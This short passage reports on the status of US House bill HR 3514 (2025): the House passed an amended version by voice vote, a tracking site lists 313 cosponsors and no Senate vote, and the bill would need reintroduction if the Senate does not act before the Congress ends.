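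The House passed an amended version by voice vote that day, so some details may differ from the July text. LegiList's *HR 3514* (2025), a record of the bill's progress, lists 313 cosponsors and shows no Senate vote. If the Senate does not pass the bill before this Congress ends on January 3, supporters will have to reintroduce it.
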